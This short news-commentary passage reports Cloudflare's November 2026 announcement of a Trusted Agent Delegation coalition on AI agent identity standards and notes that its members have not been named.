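In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which will take proposals on agent identity to standards bodies. Rijo reported that Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members. If they are all large operators and security companies, they will have more reason to work on recognising established agents than on what happens to agents they refuse.
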